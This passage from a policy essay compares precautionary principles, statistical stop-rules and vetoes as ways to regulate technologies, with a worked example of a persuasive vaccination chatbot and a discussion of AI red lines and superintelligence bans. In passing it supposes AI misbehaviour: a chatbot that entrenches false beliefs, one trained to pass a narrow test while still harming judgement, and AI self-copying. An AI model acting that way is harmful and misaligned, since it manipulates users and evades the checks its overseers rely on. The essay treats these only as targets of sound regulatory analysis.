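Lawmakers who do not want to refuse a technology outright can use a precautionary principle, which lets them act before harm is proven, or a stop-rule, which halts an activity at a set threshold. Neither settles what to do about a harm that everybody expects but some would accept for the benefits. A veto does, but only if somebody has decided in advance how much evidence is enough to apply it.

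### Four points of comparison

| | Precautionary principle | Stop-rule | Non-negotiable gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A credible threat of serious harm, before proof | A measured quantity crosses a threshold | The technology fails a test |
| What evidence lifts it | Evidence that the harm is unlikely or small | A new review or a new trial | Evidence that the technology passes the test |
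| Whether benefits count | Usually, when officials choose a measure | When officials set the threshold | No |
| Whether better quality helps | Yes, if the feared harm comes from failure | Yes, if the measured harm comes from failure | Yes, if the gate tests for failure |

The last row depends more on the harm than on the rule. If a persuasive system harms people by succeeding, a more persuasive version will reach a stop-rule's threshold sooner and give a cautious regulator more reason for concern. The rules differ more reliably in how they treat benefits, although the strongest versions of the precautionary principle also come close to ignoring them.

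### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

Governments agreed on the best-known wording of the precautionary principle at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment.

In January 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. They wanted precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. They also asked for an open and democratic process that includes the people affected and examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

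Suppose a new pesticide might kill bees, but the evidence is incomplete. Under the Rio wording, the maker can't use the gaps in the evidence as a defense, but a government may still decide that a ban would cost too much. Under the Wingspread wording, the government should act, the maker has to show the pesticide is safe, and beekeepers take part in the decision.

An earlier UN text was stricter than either. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) quotes the World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which activities "should not proceed" when people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects. Like a gate, this provision can block an activity, but it tests only whether people understand the effects. Once they do, it no longer forbids the activity, however bad the effects are.

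### Preparing for the worst case

Some philosophers turn precaution into an exact rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows how overcautious this can be. If one option is worth either 7 or 6 and another is worth either 15 or 5, someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up the chance of 15 to avoid getting 5 instead of 6.

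The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under four conditions, which he took from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

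Gardiner compares this to buying insurance. A household pays a premium it will hardly miss to avoid a loss it could not bear. He thinks the same reasoning fits climate change, where people mostly disagree about whether the conditions hold.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Almost any sensible rule would recommend a cheap precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so that case does not show what to do when precautions are expensive. *There is no core to precaution* uses examples from navigation to argue more broadly that no single decision rule can capture the variety of precautions people take.

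Cautious people can disagree about which option is cautious. The encyclopedia takes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and adding iron acetate might save it. Some scientists think the treatment will work, some think the lake will recover without it, and some think the lake will die even if treated. The example assigns −12 to the death of the lake and −5 to the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water.

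| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin recommends doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Another rule, minimax regret, picks the choice whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Adding the chemical could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by at most 7, so this rule recommends adding the chemical. Philosophers have defended both rules as versions of precaution.

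The economist Jonathan Aldred reads Gardiner's second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This reading brings precaution closest to a veto. But Gardiner's first condition limits maximin to cases where nobody knows the probabilities. Once researchers can estimate them, Gardiner's argument for maximin no longer holds, while a veto would still apply.

### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

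Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option carries some risk. If a government bans nuclear power as a precaution, people may burn more coal, which also damages their health. A principle that forbids anything that might cause serious harm would forbid both nuclear power and the ban on it.

He thinks the principle appears to work only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. They also neglect how unlikely a disaster is and what else a regulation might change.

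Steel describes a dilemma that critics often pose. They argue that weak precaution is trivial, because no reasonable person demands certainty before taking care, and that strong precaution contradicts itself. A common reply is that the principle should ignore very small risks. Steel rejects this reply because a precaution may itself carry a risk large enough to count.

His own answer relies on proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the threat, which he defines by two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions. In the nuclear example, a ban is inconsistent if coal is dangerous enough to trigger the same principle. Stricter inspection of reactors might be consistent, because it doesn't send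 people back to coal.

This is a good reply to Sunstein, but it makes precaution less like a veto. Officials have to examine the harm a precaution would do and prefer the cheaper option, so they are already weighing trade-offs.

A veto avoids Sunstein's problem more crudely. It tests only the technology, not the refusal, so it always produces a decision. But its holder may ignore the harm that refusing does. The Delaney Clause, for example, could keep out a new pesticide and leave a more dangerous one in use. People who design vetoes could borrow Steel's consistency requirement and ask whether the ban would fail its own test. A ban on persuasive AI might well fail a test of human agency if it required the authorities to monitor home computers.

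### Peterson's proof

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, claims that no version of the principle can guide decisions about catastrophic risks without breaking other rules of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the more powerful of his two proofs, which derives a contradiction from four assumptions:

1. If two acts could lead to equally bad catastrophes, people should prefer the act that is less likely to do so, provided that the risks are not negligible and the difference between them is large enough.
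2. If an act becomes more likely to bring a worse ordinary outcome instead of a better one, some reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for this. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.
3. If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people should not prefer the other.
4. People can rank any two acts, and their rankings are consistent. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.

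The conflict is mainly between the first two. Suppose a region must choose between two dams. The first has a 4% chance of bursting and will probably supply plenty of power. The second is more likely to supply only a little power, but it is also less likely to burst. By the Archimedean condition, there is some lower chance of bursting, say 2%, at which the dams are exactly equal in value. But if a gap of two percentage points is large enough to matter, precaution requires the region to prefer the second dam. It cannot prefer one dam and also rank them equally. (Peterson works with rough judgements of likelihood, so the percentages are only an illustration.)

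Boyer-Kassem's best objection is to the Archimedean condition. Supporters of precaution believe that some outcomes are so bad that ordinary gains cannot make up for them, and the condition assumes the opposite. He also points out that the proof requires a complete list of possible outcomes, while many writers think precaution matters most when nobody has one. The damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, for example, came as a surprise.

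His third objection is that Peterson's version of precaution compares only the most likely catastrophe of each act. An act that risks ten separate catastrophes, each with a 2% chance, could therefore look safer than an act that risks one catastrophe with a 5% chance.

In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) proves similar results without assuming that people can compare every pair of outcomes or likelihoods. One result rules out treating two acts as equally acceptable whenever they carry the same risk of catastrophe. If two dams each had a 4% chance of bursting and one supplied more power, that policy would give the region no reason to choose the better dam. But a cautious person could use the power supply to break the tie, and Stewart accepts that supporters of precaution may want to do so. Stewart weakens the Archimedean condition in Peterson's second proof but doesn't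 remove it.

Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, concludes from related proofs that it is hard to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Supporters of a veto can accept all of this because they already reject such trade-offs, but they then face the problem of risk described in the previous section.

### Interim looks in clinical trials

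Stop-rules are most developed in medicine. Researchers who run a long trial check the results before the end, so that patients do not keep taking a harmful treatment or miss out on a good one. Each extra check raises the chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist. The usual test calculates *z*, the difference between two groups divided by its standard error (how much the difference would typically vary by chance). If the treatment has no effect, *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time in a single check. But researchers who check five times, and stop as soon as *z* leaves that range, will wrongly find an effect about 14% of the time.

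In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that start high and come down. With *K* evenly spaced looks, the boundary at look *k* is

z = C√(K/k)

For five looks and an overall error rate of 5%, *C* is about 2.04, which gives boundaries of 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. Early results come from few patients, so the researchers stop early only if the evidence is overwhelming. The last boundary is close to 1.96, so a trial that runs to the end needs only slightly stronger evidence than it would have needed without the earlier looks.

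An independent monitoring board usually sees the interim results and advises whether to stop. It generally treats the stop-rule's boundaries as guidance, so stopping is not automatic. A board may let a trial continue past a boundary to learn about side effects, or recommend stopping before one because of a danger nobody had planned to measure.

In 1989 researchers stopped part of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs against irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 56 of the 730 patients taking them died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. That difference gives a *z* of about 3.9, which would cross every boundary above except the first. The researchers discovered the harm because they counted deaths as well as heartbeats. Likewise, a stop-rule for a persuasive chatbot would be useless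 if it counted only complaints.

### SPICE and its five criteria

Reviewers of a British climate project asked about success as well as safety. SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Three research councils funded it from 2010 to 2013. The team wanted to fly a balloon one kilometre up and spray water from it through a long hose, a test described in National Academies slides as the UK's first field trial of climate-engineering technology. The test was meant to show how the equipment behaved, and the water would not have cooled anything.

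The councils made the test subject to a stage gate, a review that a project must pass before its next phase. In June 2011 a panel of two social scientists, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and an adviser to an environmental group assessed the plan. Fondazione Bassetti (2013) lists the five criteria:

1. The team has identified and managed the risks, and they are acceptable.
2. The project complies with the relevant regulations.
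3. The team will communicate the project's nature and purpose clearly.
4. The team has described future applications and impacts, and has ways to review them.
5. The team has ways to find out what the public and other interested groups think.

The panel was satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three criteria. That September the main funder postponed the test, and campaigners called for it to be cancelled. In May 2012 the lead scientists cancelled it, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a dispute over a patent application for similar technology.

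Nearly all participants in a public-engagement study were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using such particles to cool the planet. They worried about what a successful experiment might lead to, a concern that the fourth criterion covered but safety reviews rarely do.

But the SPICE review panel could only advise the research councils, and its social criteria were about procedure, so a team could meet the fourth criterion by describing an alarming future and arranging to review it regularly. Nobody refused permission for the test, so the case shows that reviewers can ask social questions, but not that they will reject a project because of the answers.

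### One persuasion system under three rules

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that persuades parents to vaccinate their children, and a health service wants to use it. Critics fear that the chatbot will make people unable to revise what it has taught them. Researchers can test this by showing parents proof that one of the chatbot's claims was false and counting how many still believe it.

At first, nobody has done the test. A regulator following the Rio wording could not use the missing evidence as an excuse for doing nothing, and might require a small first release with good records. Under the Wingspread wording, the company would have to show that parents can still change their minds, and the regulator would compare the chatbot with nurses and leaflets. Gardiner's maximin rule would not apply because, although nobody knows the probabilities, the health service cares a great deal about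 the lives that vaccination would save.

A stop-rule would let the health service begin. It gives the chatbot to one group of parents and a leaflet to another, and plans to check the results five times as each group grows from 1,000 to 5,000. At the first check, 140 parents in the chatbot group still believe the false claim, compared with 100 in the leaflet group. *z* is about 2.75, below the boundary of 4.56, so the trial continues. At the second check, 280 of 2,000 parents in the chatbot group believe it, compared with 200 of 2,000 in the leaflet group. The percentages have not changed, but *z* is now about 3.9, above the boundary of 3.23, so the trial stops.

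Now suppose the law contains a veto: nobody may release a persuader if it raises the share of people who keep believing a false claim by more than two percentage points compared with a leaflet. Before the trial, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The regulator must refuse the chatbot if the company has to prove that it passes, but the company may sell it if the regulator has to prove that it fails.

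Later, a much larger study measures the chatbot's effects well. The shares are 14% and 10%, and the four-point difference is accurate to within 0.3 points. It also shows that the chatbot would save 300 children a year.

The precautionary principle is of little further use here, because the uncertainty is gone and the regulator only has to decide whether the benefit is worth the harm. The stop-rule established that the difference was real, but not that four points is too much. With 100,000 parents in each group, even a half-point difference would give a *z* of about 3.7 and cross most of the boundaries.

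The veto clearly rules out the chatbot, so the 300 lives are lost. A more persuasive model that left 18% of parents still believing the claim would fail by a wider margin. But with these numbers, most people would probably think that even the first model should have been allowed. Lawmakers take that risk when they set a threshold before they know the benefits. The company could also train the chatbot to correct its own mistakes. If the share fell to 11%, the chatbot would pass, even if it still changed just as many minds.

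### How much proof a gate needs

The example leaves out the most common situation, in which a study's estimate is close to the two-point limit. If the study estimates a difference of 2.4 points, with a margin of 0.8 either way, the true figure could be from 1.6 to 3.2. The burden of proof then decides the case, because a company that must prove its chatbot is under the limit fails, and so does a regulator who must prove it is over.

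This lets benefits influence a decision that was supposed to exclude them. Officials who want the chatbot can demand overwhelming proof that it crosses the line, and officials who dislike it can act on weak evidence. Steel discusses a related argument from the philosophy of science, that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Someone who thinks about 300 children when setting the standard of proof is weighing harms against benefits, even if the rule forbids it.

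A veto therefore needs both a line and a standard of proof, fixed in advance. Under the Delaney Clause, a finding of cancer in an appropriate animal test is enough. The veto on military AI that Sahoo and colleagues propose is vaguer, because a "credible" risk of military use can trigger it and people will disagree about what is credible.

Precaution could supply the missing standard of proof, since some philosophers treat it as a rule about evidence instead of action. Hans Jonas, for example, wanted people to give pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. The philosophers John Harris and Søren Holm object that anyone who keeps discounting the evidence on one side will end up with distorted beliefs. A common answer is that scientists should keep seeking the truth while regulators, who have to prevent harm, act on weaker evidence. A legislature could use a veto to state what it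 will refuse and precaution to state how sure it must be.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a two-stage rule for AI that allows such a combination. Reviewers first exclude any use that violates minimum rights, whatever its benefits, and then weigh the remaining options in the ordinary way. The proposal is conceptual, and Ahn has not tested it.

### Too early or too late

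In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem that affects all three rules. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Police face recognition in Britain followed this pattern. The government promised a law only after forces had used live scanning for a decade.

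The Collingridge dilemma affects stop-rules most, because a stop-rule needs both a measured harm and someone who is still able to stop. A city's camera network can't be halted in a day, as a trial can. If the harm is that people become less willing to object, waiting to measure it could also weaken the pressure to act on it. The bodies that measure a harm may also lack the power to act on their results. Schwab and colleagues found this to be true of almost all the bodies that evaluate AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

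A veto has the opposite weakness. It can come early enough to matter, but the people imposing it have to guess at the technology's effects. Collingridge preferred to develop technologies in small steps and keep them flexible, so that people could correct mistakes easily. That is good advice for most technologies, though it assumes people will notice the mistakes.

The rule remains difficult to write even if we wait for better knowledge. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that could do AI research. The interviews covered red lines, defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. In the terms used here, a red line is closer to a stop-rule than to a veto. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines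 were a good idea.

Several participants described what the study calls the specification problem. A vague limit such as "autonomous self-improvement" is hard to measure, but a precise one, such as a score on a particular test, stops matching the danger people were worried about. One participant feared that limits would be set either too early, blocking useful work, or too late to be useful. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory progress reports.

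Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. But the problem is real, and the chatbot example has it too. Clinging to one false claim is easy to count, but it is only a small part of losing one's judgement. A company could train its chatbot to pass that test and still damage people's judgement in other ways.

Banning an observable activity, such as scraping faces, reduces the drift, but it also bans harmless versions of that activity.

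### Two appeals from 2025

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international limits with strong enforcement. The call is not itself a gate, because it leaves governments to choose the limits. Its organisers' suggestions include bans on uses such as mass surveillance and on AI behaviours such as self-copying. Any of these could become a veto if governments allowed no exceptions and checked systems before release. Governments do not appear to have agreed on such limits by early December 2026.

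A month later the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories want it to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably", and strong public support for doing so. This is a moratorium rather than a permanent ban, because meeting both conditions would end it.

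The first condition covers harm from failure. A superintelligence that did exactly what its owners wanted might satisfy it and still leave everybody else with little power. People who object to that outcome can rely only on the second condition, "strong public buy-in". Buy-in is as hard to measure as the consensus that Lander and his colleagues wanted for genome editing, and it lets benefits count in the same indirect way.

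Legislators have since taken up the idea. In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. Opponents raise the specification problem, arguing that no precise threshold separates superintelligence from other advanced AI.

### The seven cases compared

The table takes one main rule from each case, except that food law has two.

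| Case | Holder | Stated ground | Exceptions | What lifts the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food law: Delaney Clause | US Congress, through the FDA | Cancer | None for benefits or small doses | An act of Congress | In force for additives; pesticides removed in 1996 |
| Food law: BST | Council of the EU | Milk surpluses and small farms, later animal welfare | Dairy imports and production for export | A new EU decision | Permanent ban since 2000 |
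| Heritable genome editing: Oviedo Convention | Countries that ratified it | Fear of people made to order | Research on embryos | Amendment or withdrawal | Unchanged after a review in 2022 |
| Face recognition: EU ban on live police use | EU lawmakers | Constant surveillance, and biased errors | Missing people, serious threats, 16 kinds of crime | A change in the law | In force since February 2025 |
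| Manipulation: AI Act | EU lawmakers | Distorted behaviour that causes significant harm | Scientific research | A change in the law | No fine apparent by early December 2026 |
| Persuasive AI: OpenAI's 2023 framework | OpenAI | Power to change beliefs cheaply | None for benefits, but safeguards could lower a rating | The company's own decision | Never blocked a release; dropped in 2025 |
| Autonomous weapons: ban on targeting people | Governments, if they adopt it | Human dignity and the laws of war | Attacks on military objects | A change in the treaty | Talks continue until 2028 |
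| Mass surveillance: Anthropic's contract terms | Anthropic | Fundamental rights | Surveillance of foreigners | The company's own decision | The Defense Department used other suppliers |

In every row of the table, whoever made the rule can change it, so "non-negotiable" describes how officials must apply the rule, not how long it will last. Rules changed least when their makers had to act together to change them. The Oviedo Convention has kept its wording since 1997, while OpenAI removed its persuasion rule in less than 18 months.

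### Do objections to success turn into objections to failure?

The history of BST suggests that when people object to a technology because of what its success would do, the objection survives only after somebody rewrites it as a complaint about a defect. The Council first worried that the hormone would work so well that it would drive small farms out of business, but eventually banned it because it made cows ill.

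Virginia's law on police face recognition fits just as well, because an accuracy test replaced a near-ban. Two other cases fit in part. The organisers of the genome-editing summits kept their demand for safety but dropped their demand for broad consensus. The Red Cross has put less weight on ethical objections to autonomous weapons and more on legal ones, which better engineering might answer.

The other cases don't fit. The Delaney Clause was always about a physical harm, so there was nothing to rewrite. OpenAI dropped its objection to persuasive models without replacing it with a complaint about defects. San Francisco's supervisors found in 2019 that the danger face recognition posed to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits", and voters later loosened the city's surveillance rules without disputing that finding. Anthropic gave the Defense Department a technical reason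 in private, but in public it cited only fundamental rights.

Manipulation law changed in a different way when the AI Act added a harm requirement that Europe's ban on subliminal advertising lacks. This moves the legal test towards something a court can observe, but does not limit it to technology that fails, because a system that works perfectly can still cause harm.

That may also explain the cases that do fit. Each time, the new ground matched a test that some institution already used. For BST, there was already a directive on animal welfare. NIST was already measuring accuracy, and the laws of war already protected soldiers who surrender. Where the law accepts social grounds, as Norway's Gene Technology Act and the EU's 2015 directive on GM crops do, nobody needs to restate them in other terms.

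This explanation is retrospective, and the seven cases were chosen because people had argued over such rules, so they can't show how often the rewriting happens. The effects of rewriting also vary. The new justification has kept BST off European farms for more than 25 years, whereas Virginia's police could use face recognition again as soon as the software was accurate enough.
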